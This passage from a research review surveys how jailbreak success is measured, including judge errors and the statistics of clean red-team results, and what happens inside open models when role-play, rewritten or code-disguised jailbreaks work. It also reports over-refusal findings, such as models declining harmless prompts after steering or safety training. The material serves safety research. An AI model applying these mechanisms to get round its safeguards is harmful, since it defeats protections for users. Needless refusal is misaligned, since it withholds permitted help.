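A tester who knows *t* and *f* can calculate the true rate: *a* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*t* − *f*). Here, the true rate is (0.33 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30), or 5 percent. But this estimate is very sensitive to *f* when successes are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged 28 percent of failures instead of 30, the same reported rate would imply a true rate of 8 percent.

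A much better judge helps, but most of the successes it reports can still be false when real ones are rare. Timm and colleagues checked the judge used for FAR.AI's leaderboard against human labels on 600 replies. It wrongly flagged 2.3 percent of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6 percent of successful ones. If 5 percent of attempts truly succeed, about 64 percent of the successes reported by a judge with these error rates are real. If only 0.5 percent succeed, 14 percent are real, the same as for the crude judge above. Someone testing a very robust model therefore needs people to read the flagged replies, even with a judge this accurate.

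A second judge can do some of this reading. In Noumi and colleagues' example, it checks only the replies the first judge flagged, catches 85 percent of the real successes and wrongly flags 10 percent of the failures. The share of reported successes that are real rises from 14 to 57 percent. The calculation assumes the two judges make unrelated mistakes. If they always make the same ones, the second adds nothing, so giving one model two different instructions is a poor substitute for using two different judges.

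An attack success rate can also be too low because some replies can't be scored, either because they arrive incomplete or because the provider blocks them. Noumi and colleagues found that many testing tools record these replies as failed attacks. They suspect that unscoreable replies are more common when an attack is working, which would make the model look safer than it is. They recommend reporting these replies as a separate category.

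### Judges don't make the same errors everywhere

A judge with the same error rates on every model and every attack would distort the success rates but usually leave them in the right order. If its error rates differ between models, it can make equally vulnerable models look different. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two models, and the judge labels 80 percent of replies correctly for both. The measured success rates still average 46 percent for one model and 60 percent for the other, because the judge misses more successes on the first and raises more false alarms on the second. Overall accuracy hides this difference, so a tester has to report the rates of missed successes and false alarms for each model.

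Changing the judge can reverse which of two models appears more vulnerable to a jailbreak. In results that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, a rule-based judge gave the same jailbreak a success rate of 24 percent on Claude Haiku and 40 percent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64 percent on Haiku and 36 percent on Sonnet.

An attack's measured success rate can also depend heavily on the judge. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani and translated the replies back. This attack had the highest success rate of their eight under the refusal-phrase judge, at 96 percent, and the lowest under the language model with scoring instructions, at 2.7 percent. When they read the final replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English, without refusing it or helping with it.

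*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four automated judges with human labels on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the purpose caught 97 percent of the harmful replies, and 84 percent of the replies it flagged were harmful. Three small general-purpose models flagged harmless replies less often in most cases, but caught only 6, 17 and 65 percent of the harmful ones. Gao hadn't tuned their instructions, so larger models with better instructions might do well. The test still shows that the same replies can produce very different success rates depending on the judge.

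The judge's error rate also varies by subject. Timm and colleagues' judge wrongly counted 7.6 percent of failed attempts to get help with chemical weapons as successes, but less than 3 percent in every other area. It missed a third of the successes in biology and 11.4 percent of those in cybersecurity. Differences between these areas on a leaderboard therefore partly reflect the judge's errors.

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result. They collected human labels for 6,642 replies produced by five kinds of attack on four open models, and tested four widely used judges against those labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. For plain requests, one judge correctly labelled 45 percent of Llama-3.1-8B's replies and 58 percent of a Gemma model's.

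To save effort, the researchers had people label only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample contains few of the clear refusals that any judge would get right. The figures show that judges are poor at telling real successes from plausible false alarms, but they are weak evidence of how accurate judges are on all replies. Still, when an attack rarely works, its measured success rate depends on telling the two apart.

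Attacks that rely on many retries gained the most from judges' mistakes. In one comparison, an attack with up to 10,000 tries per request had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They also found kinds of request on which nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. As a partial remedy, they suggest collecting several flagged replies to each request, since they are less likely to all be false alarms.

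### What a clean result shows

Sometimes a test finds no failures at all. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much such a result should change someone's mind. The calculation compares two possible harm rates, a higher rate *p*₁ and a lower rate *p*₀, where the harm rate is the share of test prompts that draw a harmful reply. If *n* prompts are independent and none of them draws one, the likelihood ratio is

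[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

This ratio is the probability of a clean result under the higher rate, divided by its probability under the lower one. A ratio of 1 means the result favours neither rate, and a ratio near 0 strongly favours the lower one. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of the popular benchmark AdvBench. The last column assumes that the two rates seemed equally likely before the test.

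| Rates compared | Chance of a clean result under each | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the higher rate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% | 0.5% and 7.4% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 59% and 77% | 0.77 | 44% |

The clean result is good evidence for the lower rate in the first case but very weak evidence in the second, because 520 prompts would probably miss such a rare harm under either rate.

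If none of 520 prompts produces a harmful response, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the harm rate is below 0.57 percent, or about one in 174. But about 95 percent of tests this size would miss a harm that occurs once in 10,000 prompts.

A harm that is ten times rarer takes about ten times as many prompts to test for. Suppose a tester is comparing two possible rates of harm, one half as large as the other. For a clean result to make the higher rate ten times less likely relative to the lower one, the test needs 458 prompts when the higher rate is 1 percent, about 4,600 at 0.1 percent and about 460,000 at 0.001 percent. Kaur assumes that a tester could feasibly run at most 100,000 independent prompts. With that limit, a clean result can't even halve the odds of the higher rate relative to the lower one if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Such a rate would still matter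 for a popular assistant. At one harmful reply per 100,000 prompts, ten million similar prompts would produce about a hundred harmful replies.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model a hundred times worse than an unnecessary delay, and initially thinks the two rates are equally likely. A clean result should reassure the regulator only if its likelihood ratio is 0.01 or less. That requires 915 prompts when the higher rate is 1 percent and about 92,000 when it is 0.01 percent.

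Comparing two models' harm rates takes more prompts than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.5 percent and 1 percent, a tester needs about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520 prompts for each, the chance is about 23 percent. Small differences near the top of a leaderboard may therefore be due to luck.

Kaur concludes that benchmarks of ordinary size are useful for common harms, and that developers should look for other kinds of evidence about very rare ones.

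### A test that breaks every model

Harm rates depend on the test as well as the model, so Kaur also gives a version of the calculation for any red-teaming procedure. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the procedure gets a harmful reply from a model with an unacceptable level of risk, and *q*₀ the chance that it gets one from an acceptable model. The evidence in one clean trial, which Kaur calls the per-trial discrimination, is

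*κ* = |log₂[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]| bits.

Each bit halves the odds that the model is unacceptable. The rates in the table are invented.

| Success on unacceptable models | Success on acceptable models | Clean trials | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 1 | 3.17 bits |
| 90% | 85% | 5 | 2.92 bits |
| 90% | 90% | Any number | 0 bits |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 520 | 0.38 bits |

The first three procedures have the same success rate against an unacceptable model. One clean trial of the procedure in the top row reduces the odds that the model is unacceptable by a factor of nine, while the third can't distinguish acceptable models from unacceptable ones. At the rates in the bottom row, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match one clean trial of the top-row procedure.

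A test can have a very high attack success rate and provide no information about how well an assistant guards its password. If the password is *heron*, the tester could ask the assistant to repeat the word *heron*, and the judge could search the reply for it. Nearly every assistant would fail this test, including one that would never reveal a secret.

To estimate *q*₁, a tester must run the procedure on a model known to be unsafe. Kaur notes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report how often their tests succeed on them. Estimating *q*₀ is harder because it requires a model that people agree is safe enough. The estimates also apply poorly to a model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them.

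### Independence and representativeness

Kaur's formulas use the number of independent trials, which in most tests is smaller than the number of prompts. When an expert sends a hundred messages and adapts each to the previous reply, the whole campaign is one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different person or a new search.

Benchmarks have a similar problem because many of their prompts are variations on one template. A standard correction divides the number of prompts by

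1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but dependence of this kind always makes a clean result less informative.

Developers' reports don't always contain enough detail for the correction. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 stated that the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. The testers sampled five replies to each prompt, but the report didn't give the number of bad replies among the 1,640. A reader can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a bad reply.

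The test prompts also have to represent the ones that matter. Kaur compared two popular benchmarks with 9,089 questions from real users and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real questions. The users were mostly asking ordinary things, so this doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. But a test with no successful attacks puts an upper limit on the success rate only for prompts like those tested.

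Some benchmark prompts aren't harmful. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks included ten prompts meant to break OpenAI's rules on political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break the rules for one prompt, be borderline for seven and be clearly allowed for two. Several asked only whether the model could help with a campaign. The comparison had reported success rates above 80 percent in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and presented them as a sign of weak safeguards.

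Success rates are also hard to compare across topics, because nobody has matched the difficulty of the prompts. A higher success rate for fraud than for hate speech may only mean that the fraud prompts were easier to answer without breaking a rule.

### What a single failure proves

One real failure disproves the claim that a model never behaves in a certain way. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and exempt it from their criticism because it doesn't require measuring a rate. The prompts needn't be representative, and the number of earlier attempts doesn't matter.

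How much a reported failure proves depends on how likely the report is to be false. In Kaur's analysis, if a procedure has a probability *ε* of reporting a reproduced failure when the model is incapable of it, a reported failure multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/*ε*. With a 1 percent chance of a false report, the odds rise a hundredfold. A clean benchmark result barely lowers the odds, because a model capable of a rare failure would usually pass too.

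For the password, a tester can make *ε* tiny by having the company replace *heron* with a random string of twelve letters, which the tester doesn't know, and then repeating the attack. If the model outputs the string, the tester can practically rule out a lucky guess. Harmful advice is harder to verify, and an expert usually has to confirm that the reply would really help someone.

An attack success that doesn't recur, like most of AutoRISE's on GPT-5.4, may still be real. A prompt that works 2 percent of the time has a 36 percent chance of failing on all of 50 further tries. The tester should keep the model's original reply and report how many repeats succeeded.

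A single failure is weak evidence of how often failures happen, and it can even be reassuring. If a model's harm rate is either 1 or 0.5 percent, one harmful reply among 520 prompts favours the lower rate, because the higher one would produce about five on average. If the rate is either 0.1 or 0.05 percent, the same result favours the higher rate, but only slightly, with a likelihood ratio of 1.54.

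## What happens inside a model when a jailbreak works?

An attack success rate doesn't show whether a model missed the harm in a request or detected it and answered anyway. To find out, researchers compare the model's activations on plain harmful requests, harmless requests and successful jailbreaks. In the open models they have examined, role-play prompts mostly leave the internal signal of harm in place but weaken its effect on refusal. Other disguises, such as writing the request as computer code, seem to stop the model from detecting the harm. Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

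### A direction that controls refusal

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

*r* = [*x*(*a*₁) + … + *x*(*a*ₙ)] / *n* − [*x*(*b*₁) + … + *x*(*b*ₙ)] / *n*.

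The *a*'s are harmful instructions, the *b*'s are harmless ones, *n* is 128, and *x* is the residual stream at a chosen layer and token. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, averaging (5, 2) on harmful instructions and (1, 2) on harmless ones. Then *r*, the difference between these averages, is (4, 0), so only the first number separates the two groups.

Chat models use a few special tokens to mark the end of the user's message and the start of the reply. The researchers calculated a candidate *r* at each of these tokens in every layer, then used a separate set of instructions to choose the one that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects.

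Removing one direction from a model's activations made the model stop refusing most harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the poses could be dangerous. Removing the direction barely changed most scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics. Because these interventions changed only the activations, the direction must influence refusal.

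In the same work, the researchers took an early look inside a jailbreak by testing one garbled adversarial string, of the kind that GCG produces, on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions alone, with the adversarial string, and with a random string of the same length. At the last token of the prompt, the refusal direction was strongly present for the plain instructions and for those with random strings. With the adversarial string, the activations looked much like those for harmless instructions.

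Part of the change came from the eight attention heads (parallel units within the attention part of a layer) that contribute most to the refusal direction. These heads normally draw on the tokens of the harmful instruction, but when the adversarial string was present, they drew on the string instead. This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence comes from one string and one small model.

Later work found more than one direction of this kind. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a 2025 finding by Wollschläger and colleagues that a family of directions could control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusing for safety and refusing because a request is unclear, and found a different direction for each. But steering along any of them produced a similar trade-off between refusing and over-refusing.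 A single direction therefore seems to be a useful summary of how to change refusal, but an incomplete description of how models represent it.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Arditi and colleagues compared harmful instructions, which the models refused, with harmless ones, which the models did not refuse. The resulting direction could therefore represent harm, refusal or both, and the researchers acknowledged that its meaning was unclear.

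To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, also examined harmful requests that a model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for the answered harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the special tokens that follow the request, they resembled those for other answered requests. The activations for the refused harmless requests resembled those for other harmless requests at the first position and those for other refused requests at the second. The activations thus reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt.

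This gave the researchers two directions, one for harmfulness and one for refusal. In Llama 2, the two had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 1 means they point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions represented different things. The researchers therefore asked models whether a given prompt could cause harm, allowing only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, models normally answer "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a harmful request, models normally answer "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". If the refusal direction had made the request seem more harmful,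 the answer would have stayed "Certainly".

In the comments on the researchers' summary of their work, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question isn't a refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by making words of refusal more likely. It is therefore unclear whether these models represent the general idea of declining a request.

On jailbreak prompts, the refusal signal was generally low, but for some of them the harmfulness signal stayed high. The researchers used this to build Latent Guard, a detector that classifies prompts by the harmfulness signal, regardless of whether the model refuses. On jailbreaks that use persuasion, it was right 75 percent of the time with the Qwen2 model, compared with 17.8 percent for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content. The activations evidently still contain a good deal of information about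 harm even when the model doesn't refuse.

### Personas, rewrites and code

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, a study from Microsoft and two Chinese universities, asked whether different jailbreaks affect the two signals differently. They examined three attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B:

- a "Do Anything Now" prompt, which gives the model a persona without rules
- PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the request
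- CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task.

They measured harmfulness and refusal at the same two places in the prompt as Zhao and colleagues. They also measured both during the answer, averaging activations over its first 32 tokens. For the answer, they computed new directions by comparing harmful answers with harmless ones, and refusals with harmful answers.

The coordinates in this table are invented, but they show the pattern the researchers reported for successful attacks on Llama-3.1-8B. A value near 0 is typical of harmless requests, and a negative value means the activations point away from the direction.

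| Request | Harm signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Harm signal in the answer | Refusal signal in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, asked plainly | 0.8 | 0.8 | Model refuses | Model refuses |
| Harmful, with a persona | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harmful, rewritten | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Harmful, disguised as code | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

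The persona suppressed the refusal signal, but the model still represented the request as harmful. The rewrites suppressed the harmfulness signal but not the refusal signal. The code disguise suppressed both.

During the answer, both signals returned strongly for the persona and the rewrites but only weakly for the code disguise. Chua and colleagues conclude that the model detected the harm in what it was writing, but too late to change its answer. In the password example, an assistant playing a butler might show signs of detecting a leak only after it had started to write *heron*.

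The model answered the rewritten requests even though the refusal signal was present, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that this signal alone decides the outcome. The signal may have been too weak, or the model may also rely on other signals. Rewriting may also have made the request milder. Chua and colleagues suggest that the rewrites resemble educational questions, which could explain why the harm signal fell below its level for ordinary harmless requests.

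The pattern is less certain on Qwen. One part of the paper's appendix reports moderate to high values on both signals for persona prompts and rewrites, with the persona prompts closer to plain harmful requests. But another part reports a negative harm signal for rewrites on both models. Only the code disguise clearly had the same effect on both models, making the prompt look harmless.

### Training the two signals to rise together

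If some attacks suppress refusal but leave the harm signal intact, tying the two signals together should make those attacks harder. Chua and colleagues built a training method on this idea, also called HARC, for harmfulness-and-refusal coupling. For a harmful request, part of the training loss (the quantity that training tries to reduce) is

loss = max(0, *m* − *h*) + max(0, *m* − *f*).

*h* and *f* are the cosine similarities of the activations with the harmfulness and refusal directions, and *m* is the minimum that both should reach. If *m* were 0.5, the persona request in the table would have a loss of 0 + 0.8, all from the missing refusal signal. For a harmless request, the loss increases if either similarity rises above zero. The method applies the same rule to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Other terms in the loss train the model to write refusals to harmful requests and keep its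 answers to harmless ones close to the original model's.

The table compares HARC with ordinary refusal training on the same data. The last column gives the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts from XSTest that the model refused. The other columns give attack success rates.

| Model | Rewrites (PAIR) | Persuasion | Nested fiction | Code | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 47.0% | 65.5% | 24.5% | 35.0% | 10.9% |
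| Llama, refusal training | 4.7% | 3.7% | 9.0% | 45.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama, HARC | 6.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 29.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | 74.8% | 72.8% | 63.7% | 41.7% | 9.1% |
| Qwen, refusal training | 15.7% | 27.5% | 9.0% | 50.5% | 33.9% |
| Qwen, HARC | 14.0% | 4.0% | 1.0% | 34.0% | 2.6% |

Averaged over the four attacks, HARC cut the success rate from 43.0 to 9.2 percent on Llama and from 63.2 to 13.3 percent on Qwen. Ordinary refusal training achieved much of the same reduction, so the coupling doesn't account for all of it. HARC's clearest advantage is that the models refused fewer harmless prompts. Another method, RepBend, lowered the average success rate on Qwen to 1.9 percent, but the model then refused every harmless prompt in the test. HARC hardly changed average scores for general ability.

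Code disguises remained the hardest attack to stop, as the theory predicts, because linking refusal to detected harm does little when the model fails to detect the harm. The researchers also argue that a code prompt gives the training almost nothing to adjust, because its activations are nearly at right angles to both directions. This second argument is doubtful, since a cosine changes fastest at right angles. A simpler possible explanation is that the training data contained few or no code disguises.

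Versions of HARC trained only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced harmful answers about as much, on average, as the full method. This result fits the theory less well, because if a model sometimes recognises harm only while answering, training on the prompt alone should leave a large gap in protection. The two versions protected against different attacks, and combining them mainly reduced needless refusals. The tests did not include the persona prompt from the earlier analysis or any attack adapted to HARC. An attacker with access to the weights could undo the protection by fine-tuning.

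### The parts of a role-play prompt

A persona prompt usually contains more than a persona. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, separated three parts of such prompts: the persona, the scenario, and a suffix that gives the task, the rules and the answer format. In the password example, the persona might be a butler, the scenario a dinner party at a castle, and the suffix an instruction to reply in the form of a guest list.

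The researchers wrote four role-play templates and applied them to 920 harmful requests from two benchmarks. They paired each request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, so "What is the password?" might be paired with "What is the password policy?" They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. Depending on the model and benchmark, the models refused 41.0 to 99.4 percent of the harmful requests without a template, but at most 10.4 percent on average with one.

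To see what had changed inside, the researchers subtracted the average activations for the harmless requests from those for their harmful partners. They did this without a template, which gives a difference *r*, and with one, which gives a difference *d*. They then calculated how much of the original difference remained:

score = (*d* · *r*) / (*r* · *r*).

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If *r* is (4, 0) and *d* is (3, 2), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. If *d* is (0.4, 3), the score is only 0.1. In the second case, the harmful and harmless requests still differ, but mostly in a direction unrelated to the original difference.

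On one benchmark, three of the models had enough requests of both kinds to compare those that the template got past refusal with those that the model still refused. These are the scores in the later layers:

| Where the researchers measured | Template removed the refusal | Model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75 to 0.80 | Not compared here |
| Just before the answer | 0.09 to 0.14 | 0.26 to 0.30 |

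When a template worked, most of the difference inside the model between harmful and harmless requests was still present at the request, but little of it remained where the answer begins. The researchers call the presumed link between these two places the safety relay. They report that the signal weakens between them but don't claim to have found the mechanism that carries it.

The comparison is less reliable for Llama and Qwen because their plain prompts included a short system message and their role-play prompts didn't. Gemma had no system message in either case and showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 at the request and 0.11 before the answer. The system message therefore can't explain the whole effect.

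### Eight combinations

The researchers then tested all eight combinations of persona, scenario and suffix, from the plain request to the full template, on 457 pairs of requests. This time they kept the system message the same. They counted an answer as harmful compliance only if it gave concrete help towards a harmful goal.

Adding the scenario to a prompt that already had the suffix raised harmful compliance by 38.4 percentage points on average. Adding the suffix to a prompt that already had the scenario raised it by 53.7 points. Both steps end with the same prompt, so the suffix alone must have produced 15.3 points more harmful compliance than the scenario alone. Adding the persona to the other two raised it by only 12.4 points. The scenario and the suffix had larger effects together than separately. A tester who removes one part at a time from a full template could therefore judge each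 part's importance differently from one who adds each part by itself to a plain request.

The researchers tested whether these parts act through the activations just before the answer by editing only those activations and leaving the prompt unchanged. They shifted the activations by the average difference in activations between prompts without a given part and prompts with it. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, on 258 requests that they hadn't used to design the edits.

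| Part whose effect the edit reverses | Other parts present | Llama | Gemma | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Suffix | −54.5 | −71.7 | −36.5 | −13.2 |
| Suffix | Scenario | −29.4 | −33.1 | −10.9 | −35.0 |
| Scenario | Persona and suffix | −14.1 | −68.1 | −10.1 | +0.4 |
| Suffix | Persona and scenario | +1.6 | −10.4 | −4.1 | +2.6 |
| Persona | Scenario and suffix | −3.7 | −16.1 | +0.5 | +0.2 |

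When the prompt had no persona, the edits reduced harmful compliance in all four models, and refusals rose by similar amounts. The same kind of edit often had little effect when the prompt included a persona. An earlier exploratory test restored the original difference between harmful and harmless requests, and the best settings brought refusal back to 100 percent. That figure is weaker evidence because the edit was built from the same requests used to test it.

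Editing the activations to reverse the scenario's effect also raised the refusal rate on harmless requests, by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma. The activations clearly influence refusal, but changing them didn't restore the models' ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

With one template's scenario and suffix around the harmless requests, Llama gave harmful help in response to 31.4 percent of them and useful answers to only 14.3 percent. More than half of its answers were repetitive, incoherent or irrelevant. Some of the harmful content may therefore have come from the template rather than the request. In those cases, an edit that reduces harmful compliance may cancel the template's instructions without repairing a link between recognising harm and refusing.

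In Llama, the researchers also replaced the outputs of individual components with outputs recorded from the same request without the scenario or suffix. For the scenario, replacing the outputs of three attention heads in one layer cut harmful compliance by 56.2 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 49.6 to 62.6). For the suffix, the largest reduction was 33.3 points, from replacing the output of one MLP. Replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have the same effect.

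The reverse replacement had a smaller effect. Inserting the heads' outputs from prompts with the scenario into prompts without it raised harmful compliance by 20.5 points, so these heads account for only part of the scenario's effect. The researchers suspected that the heads distinguish acting out a scenario from analysing it. Their test didn't confirm this, because swapping outputs between two wordings of an instruction to analyse also changed harmful compliance.

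All but 28 of the 258 requests had appeared in earlier stages of the project, which could have influenced where the researchers looked. The results are good evidence that these components matter for the templates tested, but they don't show every step between the request and the answer.

### One signature or many?

If every successful jailbreak left the same trace inside a model, developers could train one detector for all of them. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this with 35 attack methods on 300 harmful requests. They report 10,800 attempts, although 35 times 300 is 10,500. They trained probes on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters to predict from the last token of the prompt whether an attack would succeed.

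When the training data included every attack method, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful methods out of the training data in turn and tested the probes on the missing method. Average accuracy usually fell below 70 percent and was often worse than guessing, though the probes transferred better on a Mistral model without safety training.

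The researchers conclude that different methods exploit different features of a prompt. Part of the result could also arise because some methods work far more often than others, which lets a probe predict success partly by identifying the method. Such a probe would do well on methods it was trained on and badly on a new one, even if all of them had the same final effect on the model.

The steering results are harder to explain this way. The researchers used the probes to shift activations towards or away from predicted success, without noticeably reducing general ability. A linear probe, which can only add up weighted activations, gave a single direction for these shifts. Probes with a small hidden layer can also respond to combinations of activations, and edits based on them changed the models' behaviour more. When used for defence, these edits prevented more harmful answers than a simple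 round of safety training on the same data. The nonlinear features therefore have some causal influence, although nobody has established what they represent. Kirch and colleagues also accept that there might be a universal feature their probes were too simple to find.

### Rerouting through the model

Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) looked at connections between features instead of single signals in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*. They used transcoders, which are closely related to sparse autoencoders and approximate each MLP with a few active features. For each prompt, they built a graph whose points are these features and whose links estimate how strongly one feature influenced another. The strength of a path is the product of the estimates along it.

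They compared 30 attack prompts with 30 harmless ones on Llama-2-7B. For the 20 strongest paths in each harmless graph, they measured

rerouting = |strength under attack − original strength| / original strength

and took the average. A path whose strength falls from 0.4 to 0.1 has a rerouting score of 0.75.

Four of the 30 attacks succeeded. Successful attacks had higher rerouting scores (correlation 0.46, 95 percent interval 0.19 to 0.72). The number of suppressed features had no clear relationship with success (correlation −0.13). The researchers infer that successful jailbreaks route the computation around safety features without switching them off.

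That inference goes well beyond the evidence. The comparison prompts were harmless, so safety features probably had little activity in them for an attack to suppress. The count also included any feature whose activity fell by more than half, whether or not it was related to safety. A better test would compare each attack with the plain harmful request that the model refuses.

The correlation comes almost entirely from prompts that lead from a harmless topic to a harmful one through a linking idea. Among 11 such prompts, the four successes scored at least 0.88 and the failures at most 0.67. In a further test with 500 pairs on unrelated topics, the score was zero every time because the two graphs shared no paths. The method therefore works only when the harmless prompt closely resembles the attack.

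The researchers also switched off the three features whose activation had increased most in each of the four successful attacks, but all four attacks still worked. The researchers suggest that the effect is spread over many features, but they had chosen the features by how active they were, not by how much they influenced the answer. The abstract reports experiments on several models and interventions that improved robustness, whereas the body of the paper describes one model and four failed interventions.

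### Which accounts conflict

Distinguishing a model's representation of harm from its representation of refusal resolves some apparent conflicts between studies. Arditi and colleagues found that an adversarial string suppressed the refusal direction they had identified, and noted that in earlier work such strings hardly changed a model's representation of harm. Both results can be true if the string weakens refusal but leaves the representation of harm largely unchanged.

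The accounts agree most on role-play. Zhao and colleagues, Chua and colleagues, and Chowdhury and colleagues all found prompts for which the harm signal persisted but the model didn't refuse. This fits Wei and colleagues' idea of competing objectives. Code disguises seem to better fit their other explanation, mismatched generalisation, because the model can follow the request without representing it as harmful. The two findings don't conflict, because they describe different attacks.

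Studies disagree about whether rewording a harmful request suppresses the model's harm signal. Latent Guard detected most persuasion prompts from that signal on Qwen2, while Chua and colleagues found that rewrites pushed it below zero on Llama. The difference in models or in rewriting methods might explain the conflicting results. Testing both kinds of prompt on the same model, and checking that the rewrites preserve the original harmful request, would help settle the question.

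The findings of Kirch and colleagues conflict with the claim that one simple signal predicts every successful jailbreak. They fit much better with the different patterns that Chua and colleagues found for personas, rewrites and code on Llama. A single defence may still work against jailbreaks with different causes. HARC training, which used data from a general set of harmful requests, greatly reduced three of the four attacks in its tests, but its result on code was weak.

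### From small models to current ones

Some of these findings hold across a wide range of model sizes. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Chua and colleagues applied HARC to Llama-3.1-70B, where it cut the success rate of code disguises from 68.8 to 24.2 percent and of the other three attacks to below 1 percent. Without HARC, the 70-billion-parameter model was about twice as vulnerable to code disguises as the 8-billion one, perhaps because it was better at interpreting them.

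The details transfer less well between models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most similar in the middle layers and diverge later, while in Qwen-2.5-7B they stay apart through most of the network. Chowdhury and colleagues identified attention heads in one model and tested them with one template, which gives little reason to expect heads with the same role in the same place in other models.

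The six main studies all used open models, so they provide no direct evidence about the internals of commercial ones. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which Qwen3 didn't do in the main role-play tests. If such a model recognises harm while reasoning, it can still refuse, but it may not. Chowdhury and colleagues cite earlier work in which models complied with role-play requests even after acknowledging the risk in their reasoning.

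As defences improve, researchers also have fewer successful attacks to study. Wagle and colleagues had only four, against a model released in 2023, and the best current models are much harder to break.

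## How can one show which internal change caused a particular failure?

Average differences between refused requests and successful jailbreaks show what usually changes inside a model, but not why one particular prompt worked. To find that out, a researcher has to undo a specific internal change for that prompt and check whether the model then refuses. A method from May 2026 does this on a Llama model with about six small changes per jailbreak, though it is less certain how far those changes explain the failure.

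### Reading, controlling and explaining

Suppose a bedtime story has made the company's assistant reveal *heron*. A researcher could offer three grades of evidence about what went wrong.

Reading the assistant's activations gives the weakest evidence about what caused a failure. A probe can detect from them that the story asks for the password, but the assistant may not use that information.

Changing the model's behavior by editing its activations is stronger evidence. For example, a researcher might add a refusal direction to the activations of a shop's assistant that leaked a password, and find that it no longer does. But the same edit might make the assistant refuse to give the shop's opening hours, and a strong enough edit would produce a refusal whatever had caused the leak. Stopping the leak this way therefore doesn't show that a weak refusal signal caused it.

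The strongest evidence is a small, specific internal change that restores the refusal in this case. The assistant might refuse again when the researcher restores one feature, normally active on requests for secrets, to its usual strength at the point where the daughter asks the guard. If other changes of the same size don't bring back the refusal, the researcher has good reason to think that the story worked by weakening that feature.

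### How LOCA searches for an explanation

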